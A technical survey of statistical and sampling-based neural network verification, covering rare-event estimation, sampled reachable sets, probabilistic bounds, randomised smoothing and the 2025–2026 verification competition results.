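When a network violates a property on some inputs, an engineer may want to know how often. Plain sampling can estimate the probability p of a violation, but an error of around 10% requires about 100 violations, and therefore about 100/p runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineering models in general, with 10^(r+2) runs needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻ʳ.

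Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The method requires a score that measures how close an input comes to a violation. For an image classifier, this can be the network's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the right one. A score of zero or more means a violation.

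Suppose that an input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a property fails only when x is at least 0.9999, and that the score rises steadily with x. The algorithm draws 1,000 samples and keeps the 100 with the highest scores, which lie above about 0.9. It copies these until there are 1,000 again, then moves each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take x below 0.9. The copies spread out between 0.9 and 1, and the top tenth lie above about 0.99. Repeating the process gives levels of about 0.999 and 0.9999. Each of the four levels keeps one sample in ten, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁴ = 10⁻⁴.

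If the property is true, the levels keep rising without ever reaching a violation, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a threshold and report zero. In one experiment the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A frequency that small can't be observed, and the figure is instead a product of more than a hundred estimated factors. It is meaningful only if the random steps explored the whole region at every level. The stopping rule guarantees that the algorithm's final estimate would have been below the threshold, but not that the true probability is.

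Their main test used a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network were false. Ten billion plain samples per property found no violation for eight of the 172, while splitting found one for all of them. For each of those eight, the zero-failure bound lets a tester claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That bound may well be correct even though the property is false.

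A typical run of splitting took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the ten billion plain samples. This comparison overstates splitting's advantage when violations are common, because a few thousand plain samples would then have been enough. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples with 1,000 random steps each, or ten million runs of the network per level. At those settings, splitting needs less computation than plain sampling only when violations are rarer than roughly one in a million. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

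Splitting depends on a score that leads towards the violations. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn this score instead of designing it by hand. They train a second network to place failures and normal inputs in different parts of an abstract space, then score each new input by how near it lies to the known failures. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, they estimate that splitting needs about 100,000 runs, counting one run per sample at each level rather than a thousand, compared with ten million for plain sampling. On misclassified handwritten digits, the learned score gave an average error 400 to 500 times smaller than a conventional version with tuned settings, which consistently overestimated the probability.

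The method needs examples of failures to start, so it cannot be used when none are known. Wang, Dong and colleagues also prove a bound that remains valid if the tester stops early. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. The bound does not rule out an estimate that is too low, which is the greater danger in safety work.

Importance sampling, an alternative to splitting, draws more samples from regions where failures seem likely and weights each sample to correct for this. Its estimates can be inaccurate when failures occur in several separate regions. In an example from *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) with two inputs and three failure regions, an existing adaptive method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) guards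 against this by still drawing some samples from the original distribution, which keeps every weight below a fixed limit and makes it possible to compute a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. According to Webb and colleagues, importance sampling works poorly with large numbers of inputs.

### Covering most of the probability is not covering the set

Engineers also use samples to estimate a reachable set, such as all the states a controlled vehicle can be in after ten seconds. An estimate that covers 99.99% of the probability may still miss a distant state that the vehicle can reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many samples are needed to rule out such a miss. The paper measures error by Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If the error is at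 most r, every reachable state is within r of the estimated set, and every state in the estimated set is within r of a reachable state.

Their theorems rest on three assumptions:

- The set of starting states has no thin spikes or sharp corners. Formally, any point closer than some distance r₀ to the outside of the set has a single nearest point there, a condition known as positive reach.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that the rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Two trajectories can then move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T.
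- The sampling density is everywhere at least a fixed share ρ of the uniform density, so that no part of the starting set is almost never sampled.

Together these ensure that every ball of radius r around a reachable state has at least a certain probability. If a tester draws enough samples, some will land near every reachable state. Let n be the number of state variables and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reachable state lies within r of the estimate if the number of samples is at least

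(4^n e^(nLT) R^n / (ρ r^n)) × [ln(8^n e^(nLT) R^n / r^n) + ln(1/δ)].

This assumes the estimate contains all the sampled end states. How far the estimate extends beyond the true set depends on how the engineer constructs it from the samples.

The second theorem is a lower bound. With fewer than

(e^(nLT) R^n / (2^(n+1) r^n)) × ln(1/(2δ))

independent samples, every method fails on at least one system that meets the assumptions, with probability above δ. The proof constructs two systems whose reachable sets differ by more than 2r but whose samples are hard to tell apart. No method can then be right about both.

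The table applies the formulas to an accuracy of R/10, with δ = 0.05, uniform sampling and a time so short that e^(LT) is close to 1.

| State variables | Samples needed in the worst case | Samples that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,600 | 2.6 billion |
| 10 | 11 million | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10³⁴ |

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. The bounds do match this closely in how they depend on r, but their constants differ by a factor of 2^(3n+1), or 65,536 for five variables. Both bounds grow exponentially with the number of variables and with time. If LT is 1, five variables require about 148 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

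The boxes in the ACAS Xu properties have sharp corners, so they do not satisfy the first assumption. This probably matters little for the upper bound, because the proof uses the assumption to show that a small ball around any point of the set has at least 2⁻ⁿ of its volume inside the set, and this is also true for a box. The lower bound concerns the worst case and applies only to independent samples of end states, so it does not cover samplers that choose each new point based on earlier ones, or verifiers that use the network's weights.

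In simulations of a robot arm, choosing the points adaptively helped but did not remove the effect of dimension. From the measured rates, one can work out how many times more samples it takes to halve the error:

| Robot arm | State variables | Uniform samples | Adaptively chosen samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 3 links | 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 4 links | 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

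If the error shrank at the worst-case rate, it would take 16, 64 and 256 times as many samples. This arm required fewer than that, but the number still rose with each added link.

### SobolBox: sampling in a contest of proofs

SobolBox, one of the seven tools in the 2025 verification competition, declares properties safe based on samples. It spreads points evenly over the input region with a Sobol sequence, a fixed pattern that leaves fewer gaps than random points. A standard optimiser then searches from these points for the highest and lowest outputs. SobolBox treats the extremes it finds as the network's output range and compares them with the property. Its developer, quoted by Kaulen and colleagues, describes the resulting "safe" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Sobol points are not independent, so the zero-failure bound does not apply and the confidence is not quantified.

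The organisers scored the competition under two rules because rounding made some counterexamples break a property on one computer but not on another. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property on the organisers' machine. The tolerant rule allows a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶. SobolBox had 55 results marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample under the strict rule and 437 under the tolerant one. All of these results came from three benchmarks. The table gives SobolBox's correct answers under the tolerant rule.

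| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties | Correct "safe" answers | Counterexamples found | Penalties, strict | Penalties, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 118 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 1,080 | 413 | 215 | 21 | 403 |
| sat-relu | 2 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 33 | 33 |

For networks with up to five inputs, SobolBox was wrong on one of 278 properties, an ACAS Xu property for which other tools found a counterexample. On safeNLP, whose networks classify sentences, α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox marked at least 382 of those 647 as safe.

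The strict count of 55 understates how often SobolBox was wrong. Under the strict rule, SobolBox received credit for 795 "safe" answers on safeNLP and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples. Together these exceed the number of properties by 362, so at least that many properties earned credit for both answers. The tolerant count is the better measure, although some of the violations may be very slight.

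The sat-relu benchmark encodes logical formulas, and a counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1. Such points have no volume, so a random sample from the region has zero probability of hitting one. A tool like SobolBox can find one only through its optimiser, which can move to the corners of the region.

NNV shows a similar pattern on cifar100, a benchmark of 200 image properties, probably because of its conformal mode. It received credit for 190 "safe" answers under the strict rule, but 19 of those counted as errors under the tolerant rule. α,β-CROWN proved only 100 of the properties but made no errors.

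These results fairly test sampling as a substitute for proof, but not the statistical claims described earlier. The competition requires tools to decide whether a property holds for every input. In many of the cases that SobolBox got wrong, it could still have been true that fewer than one input in 10,000 breaks the property.

### Chance inputs and hostile inputs

The argument for sampling is strongest where proof is not useful. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly misclassify some inputs, so a verifier that looks for a counterexample will either find one or run out of time. The manufacturer needs to know how often errors occur. Sampling can estimate this for any architecture and activation function, even when the tester is not allowed to see the network's weights.

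An attacker searches for the worst input instead of drawing one at random. Webb and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable in that case, because the counterexamples may have a total probability below their threshold, or even zero. In the safeNLP results, other tools found hundreds of violations in regions where SobolBox's samples and local searches had found none, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

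In collision avoidance, the inputs arise mostly by chance, but the acceptable failure rate is low. If a system made one independent decision per second, a violation probability of 10⁻⁴ would allow a wrong advisory every 2.8 hours on average. Aviation requires much lower rates for its most serious failures. A small network can be run enough times to test for such rates. A claim of one in a billion at 95% confidence takes about three billion samples, and Webb and colleagues ran their car network ten billion times in three minutes. It is harder to obtain a distribution of encounters that is itself accurate to one in a billion, including the rare geometries in which the advisory matters most.

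## How are samples combined with computed bounds?

A verifier can use samples to decide which regions to check. Computed bounds still prove the final answer, so a poor sample makes it less exact but not wrong. A verifier can also use samples as evidence in place of a bound that would take too long to compute, but then the answer is only probable, and a poor sample can make it wrong.

### Samples that guide a proof

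Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples as a guide. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), as they might when sensor noise disturbs a measurement, and calculate how likely the network is to satisfy a property. Their algorithm divides the input space into boxes, called probabilistic hulls, and sorts them into safe, unsafe and undecided. It repeats four steps:

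1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on sample inputs from this box. If some satisfy the property and others violate it, discard most of those whose outputs are far from the boundary between safe and unsafe.
3. Fit a regression tree to the remaining samples. The tree is a series of cuts, each of which divides a box in two at some value of one input, so that samples on the same side have similar outputs.
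4. Compute bounds on the network's output over each new box with CROWN. Mark the box safe if the bounds prove the property for all of it, unsafe if they prove a violation for all of it, and undecided otherwise.

The probability of safety is at least the total probability of the safe boxes, and at most one minus the total for the unsafe boxes. In the earlier network, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), the property y ≤ 0.3 holds when x is at most 0.3. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the probability of this is 72.6%. If the samples lead to cuts at 0.28 and 0.32, CROWN can prove that all inputs below 0.28 are safe and all inputs above 0.32 are unsafe, so the probability of safety lies between 71.2% and 73.9%. Worse cuts, at 0.1 and 0.6, would give a range of 57.9% to 88.5%, which is less useful but still correct.

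The guarantee is that, if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the probability of satisfying the property lies between the two computed limits.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on φ2, the property that Katz and colleagues had found to be false on 35 of 36 networks. Li and colleagues describe φ2 as a ban on the clear-of-conflict advisory, but their results fit Katz and colleagues' original rule better, since clear of conflict is normally the right advisory for a distant, slower intruder. They compared their method with ProbStar, an older tool that attaches probabilities to star sets. The table shows four of the nine networks.

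| Network | Limits from hulls | Width | Time | Limits from ProbStar | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.985 to 1.000 | 0.015 | 47 s | 0.934 to 0.997 | 0.063 | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.924 to 0.992 | 0.068 | 241 s | 0.893 to 0.980 | 0.088 | 430 s |
| 3-1 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.049 | 190 s | 0.914 to 0.970 | 0.056 | 274 s |
| 3-7 | 0.924 to 1.000 | 0.076 | 386 s | 0.912 to 0.998 | 0.086 | 465 s |

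An exact solver reports only that φ2 is false on network 3-1, while these limits show that between 2.8% and 7.7% of the input probability violates it. The hull method gave the narrower range on all nine networks. It was also faster, but it ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar did not. ProbStar's upper limit was lower on eight networks, so it found more of the unsafe inputs. Both sets of limits are guaranteed, so an engineer can use the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits.

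In principle the algorithm can make the range as narrow as the user wants. In these tests, Li and colleagues stopped it once no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, which left at least 7,600 undecided boxes on network 3-7. More inputs make the problem harder. A rocket landing controller with nine inputs has only 100 ReLUs, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network, but its ranges were 0.08 to 0.65 wide after 13 to 34 seconds, partly because the stopping threshold was looser, at 10⁻³.

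### Sampled ranges in place of proved ones

Linear bounds depend on a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input of every hidden ReLU, and loose limits lead to a loose final bound. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the proved limits with the lowest and highest values that each neuron takes on a random sample of inputs, and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The method is called PT-LiRPA, after LiRPA, a general name for methods such as CROWN.

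The example network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. One neuron in the second layer can receive values of up to 22. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 28, while the highest value among 10,000 samples is about 21.9. The table shows the effect on the network's output.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −33.0 | 18.9 |
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
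| CROWN with interval limits | −42 | 24.3 |
| CROWN with sampled limits | −34.4 | 24.2 |

The sampled limits remove most of the error in the lower bound. The comparison is somewhat biased towards sampling, because back-substitution with a well-chosen slope would have proved a limit of 24.5 for that neuron instead of 28. The sampled limit of 21.9 is slightly too low, so for the few inputs that push the neuron above it, the upper line of the ReLU is invalid and the final bound may not hold.

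The basic guarantee is that, with confidence ψ, the final bound holds for at least a fraction R of the input region's volume.

### Sharing the confidence among neurons

For a single neuron, PT-LiRPA uses the formula behind the zero-failure bound: n samples cover a share R of inputs with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. A network with m neurons needs every sampled range to be right at once. Marzari and colleagues therefore allow each neuron to miss only a share (1 − R)/m of the inputs, and demand a confidence of ψ^(1/m) for each. If different neurons fail on different inputs, the failures still add up to no more than 1 − R. The number of samples per neuron becomes

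n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

The table applies this formula with a confidence of 99%.

| Neurons | Samples per neuron for 99.9% coverage | Coverage from 350,000 samples per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,603 | 99.999% |
| 4 | 23,948 | 99.99% |
| 300 (ACAS Xu) | 3.1 million | 99.1% |
| 45,000 (image classifier) | 689 million | No guarantee |

Covering 99% of inputs with 95% confidence takes 473 samples rather than 299, because 1 − Rⁿ is the confidence for only one end of a range. The standard formula for the lowest and highest values together is 1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ. For the four-neuron example, Marzari and colleagues claim 99% confidence at 99.9% coverage from 10,000 samples, but their own formula gives about 71%.

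A bound that holds for 99.9% of inputs cannot rule out a counterexample. Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer a guarantee for every input in the region, by widening each sampled range. At the lower end they subtract

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest sampled values, p is the accepted chance of error, and a is a number estimated from the spacing of the other low values. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. If the lowest samples lie far apart, the true minimum may be well below them. The argument assumes a large sample and values that thin out towards the minimum in a regular way. With two ends per neuron, the confidence for the whole network is 1 − 2mp.

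This confidence is hard to extend to many neurons at once. On a digit classifier with 2,048 hidden neurons, Marzari and colleagues found that the margins at p = 0.01 averaged 8.8% of the lowest sampled value. At that p, the confidence for the whole network, 1 − 2mp, is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A confidence of 99% for all neurons requires p to be about 0.0000024, which makes the margins roughly 4,000 times wider. They would then be several hundred times the values they correct, too wide to tighten any bound. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for their main results, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

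Branch and bound lowers the confidence further, because the tool samples new ranges in every branch and an error in any branch can lead to a false proof. The stated confidence, however, does not depend on the number of branches.

Marzari and colleagues added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four competition benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Settled with proved limits | Time | Settled with sampled limits | Time |
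|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, φ3 | 45 of 45 | 26 s | 45 of 45 | 16 s |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 of 32 | 90 s | 32 of 32 | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with altered lighting | 70 of 72 | 1,554 s | 72 of 72 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 18 of 24 | 1,430 s | 24 of 24 | 426 s |

On the third benchmark, which uses the network with 45,000 neurons, sampling declared safe the eight properties that the proof method could not settle, so there is no proof to check those results against. In a separate test on ten images per network, sampled limits certified input changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those CROWN could prove safe.

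### A simple set with an error margin

PT-LiRPA still needs the network's weights and has to work through its layers. Hashemi and colleagues verify image segmentation networks, which label every pixel, using only the networks' outputs. They first build a simple set that contains most of the outputs, then use conformal prediction to add a margin for the rest.

Hashemi and colleagues build the simple set by running the network on up to 4,000 randomly altered versions of the same picture and taking the convex hull of the outputs, which consists of all their weighted averages. For any further output, a "clipping block" solves a linear program to find a nearby point in the hull, called the clipped output. The range of the clipped outputs is known exactly because they all lie in the hull. The margin must cover the error, which is the distance between the real output and the clipped one.

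A street scene with 12 scores per pixel has more than eight million output values, too many for the linear program. Hashemi and colleagues therefore describe each output with far fewer coordinates, chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible, and count what is lost as part of the error. For each calibration sample, they scale the error at every output value and keep only the largest scaled error, so that a single margin covers all pixels at once.

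For this setting, the guarantee is that, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of images drawn from the chosen distribution produce outputs that all lie within the computed set.

The calculation took 5.6 minutes for a lung scan network with 14.8 million parameters and 18 minutes for the street scene network. α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on both. To measure how tight the computed set was, Hashemi and colleagues drew a million more samples for one street scene. The ranges of the observed outputs were on average 53% as wide as the computed ranges, and about three outputs in a million fell outside the set. The guarantee allowed a thousand in a million, so the set was wider than necessary for that image.

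An earlier version of the method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and computed the small network's reachable set with NNV. That version could not handle changes to the entire image. The clipping block needs no training and works for any kind of change, but it gives up any proof about how inputs lead to outputs.

### Randomised smoothing

A guarantee against an attacker must cover every change to the input up to some size. Sampling an ordinary network cannot provide this guarantee, because the samples can miss a small fault. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. At run time, the system adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer, so a tiny faulty region cannot determine the result.

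Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far such a guarantee reaches. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the network gives the top class with probability p, which must be above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns that class at every input within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

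Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a Gaussian distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16.

The proof is a worst-case argument over all networks consistent with p. An attacker who changes the input by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The top class loses the most probability when its boundary is flat and perpendicular to this movement. With p = 0.99, that boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A change of length 1.16 moves the centre exactly to the boundary, where the top class has a probability of one half. After any smaller change, the top class keeps its majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

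The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could use up a distance of 1.16 by changing a single pixel completely. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the same distance changes each value by less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the procedure uses samples to find a lower bound. It guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies and then bounds its probability from 100,000 more. In the best case, the network assigns every copy to the same class and the zero-failure bound applies. Even then, the number of samples needed grows quickly with the radius. At 99.9% confidence, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

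At this setting the guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every input within distance R.

The confidence level applies to each image separately. If a tester certifies 1,000 images, up to one certificate may be false on average. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses.

### The cost of smoothing

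The method works for any architecture. In 2019 it was the only one with certified results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and certifying each image took 110 seconds. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the stated radius.

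| Radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the certified radius but obscures more of the image. The best noise level varies between images, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose it. The certificate is valid only where that choice stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. Splitting the allowed failure probability between two networks weakens the certificate little compared with splitting it among thousands of neurons. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy rose by a relative 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% on ImageNet. The second network increased running time on CIFAR-10 by about 60%.

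*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the amount of sampling by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

Smoothing also slows each decision after certification. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause more abstentions by bringing two classes close to a tie, even within the certified radius.

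Hashemi and colleagues compared their conformal method with an earlier smoothing method on a segmentation network with 66 million parameters. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing left 7% of pixels undecided and the conformal method left 0.06%. At 0.82, the figures were 39% and 0.08%. Much of this difference comes from the methods' different guarantees. The smoothing guarantee covers every change within the radius but applies only to the smoothed network, while the conformal guarantee applies to the original network but covers only 99% of changes drawn at random.

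On an aircraft, running the noisy copies would take little compute because the ACAS Xu networks are small. But the smoothed network would be a different controller, so existing proofs of properties such as φ3 would not apply to it. Engineers would also have to decide which advisory to issue when the smoothed network abstains.

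## How large a network can be verified today?

The largest network in the field's annual competition has 138 million parameters (weights and biases), and in 2026 one tool proved all 18 properties set for that network. The same tool left 77 of 200 properties undecided on networks with about 70,000 parameters. Whether a proof is feasible depends less on size than on how many inputs can vary and by how much, which activation functions the network uses, and how its developers trained it.

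### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results that the organisers presented in Lisbon in July. Thirteen tools took part. The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 properties in total. Kaulen and colleagues reported 16 benchmarks in that track the year before, under largely the same rules.

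Every property has a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, so a benchmark with many properties allows little time for each. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three machine types, of which one has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU. The eight highest-placed tools all ran on 32 virtual cores and one GPU with 24 GB of memory, which is modest hardware by machine learning standards.

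| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of properties settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample, computes bounds once and never splits a problem into cases. It settled nearly half of the properties, so much of the competition is no longer difficult.

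The overall percentages also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Almost a third of the properties come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the remaining properties.

On ACAS Xu, each tool had up to 116 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 properties, including φ7, which Reluplex could not settle. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. CORA settled 184, NeuralSAT and nnenum 183 each, and SuperSimple 92. Nine years after Reluplex, these networks are no longer hard enough to distinguish the leading tools. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks in the smaller extended track use a revised specification language that lets one property refer to several networks or to several runs of the same network. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of their properties, PyRAT 90 and Vibecheck 88.

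### Why parameter count misleads

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks, in order of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of a controller) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
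| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The properties tested on VGG16, an image classifier, range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 values in the image. If only one pixel can change, most neurons in the early layers keep a fixed value, because each depends on only a small patch of the image. The verifier's problem is then much smaller than the parameter count suggests. α,β-CROWN proved most of the 18 properties in about 10 seconds each, but the last three took about 18 minutes each. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The three slow properties probably allow the widest changes.

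The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller. In their tests, every pixel value may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, and the time limit is 100 seconds. Vibecheck proved 111 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

ACT, a lower-placed tool, reported proving all 200 properties in about a second each. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark's designers removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples and warn that the remaining ones may not expose an unsound verifier. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

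Very small networks can also be hard to verify. The lsnc network has only 275 parameters, but its properties cover large parts of a simulated quadrotor's range of states. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 properties, NNV settled 9, PyRAT settled 8, and the other tools settled none.

### What makes a property hard

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, and the bounds on each are usually much tighter. Halving the ranges of all 3,072 values in a small colour image would give 2^3072 boxes, so for images the tools split on ReLUs instead. Input splitting explains the good results on TLLVerifyBench, where the networks have only two inputs and most of the weights in the larger ones are zero. NeuralSAT settled every property in that benchmark in under 16 seconds.

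The size of the region matters as much as the number of inputs. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in a room, and the property is that a small camera movement does not change the answer. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a robot's camera moves between two frames.

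As with Reluplex, a wide region is hard mainly because it leaves many ReLUs undecided. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a benchmark, Relusplitter, that isolates this effect. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs. One way to do this uses the fact that, for x between 0 and 1, max(0, x) is simply x, which also equals

max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − x) + 0.5.

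The original ReLU is always active, so a verifier treats it exactly. Both ReLUs in the new expression are undecided, so the linear bounds from CROWN allow a value of 0.75 at x = 0.5, although the true value is still 0.5. The rewrite makes the proof harder without changing the network's behaviour. The benchmark contains 120 original and rewritten problems, some from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120, NeuralSAT settled 108, PyRAT 94 and NNV 57.

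Splitting makes a ReLU linear, but for many other nonlinear functions each split only reduces the error without removing it. A transformer, for example, multiplies values that all depend on the input and passes some of them through an exponential function, and these operations stay nonlinear however often the verifier splits their range. The transformers in the benchmark are already simplified, with two or three layers and an easier form of normalisation.

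The traffic sign networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, its output can be −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

### How the choice of problems affects the results

Benchmark designers often leave out problems that would not distinguish one tool from another. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could handle, and about 18% of the images they kept had known counterexamples. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and an improved version of it, therefore proved none of the remaining properties, although it found 33 counterexamples. For the vision transformers, the designers removed properties that were easy to prove or easy to refute.

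The share of solved problems is not an estimate of how many images a tool could verify in practice, because easy proofs and refuted properties have been removed. The tools look weaker without the easy proofs than they would on ordinary images. Removing refuted properties also makes the networks look more robust than they are, since nearly every property left is one that attackers failed to break.

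The share of properties a verifier settles can depend heavily on which properties are chosen and how much time it is given. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it settled 95% of them. For the competition, Kaulen chose ten properties per network: four that had taken less than 100 seconds, three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. On these 60 properties, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 63%, Vibecheck 55% and PyRAT 27%.

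The selection of benchmarks may also favour some tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers. The team chose network types that its tool supports, although it also put itself at a disadvantage by filtering out problems that its own basic method solves. Teams may also tune their tools to each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues want to reduce such tuning and would like benchmarks designed to track progress from one year to the next.

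### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers who have not yet finished training can make the later proof easier. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training images. Certified training adds a second loss, computed from bounds on the outputs over a whole region around each image. The six classifiers in Kaulen's benchmark use a method called MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on attacked images with the loss from interval bounds:

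total loss = (1 − α) × loss on attacked images + α × loss from interval bounds.

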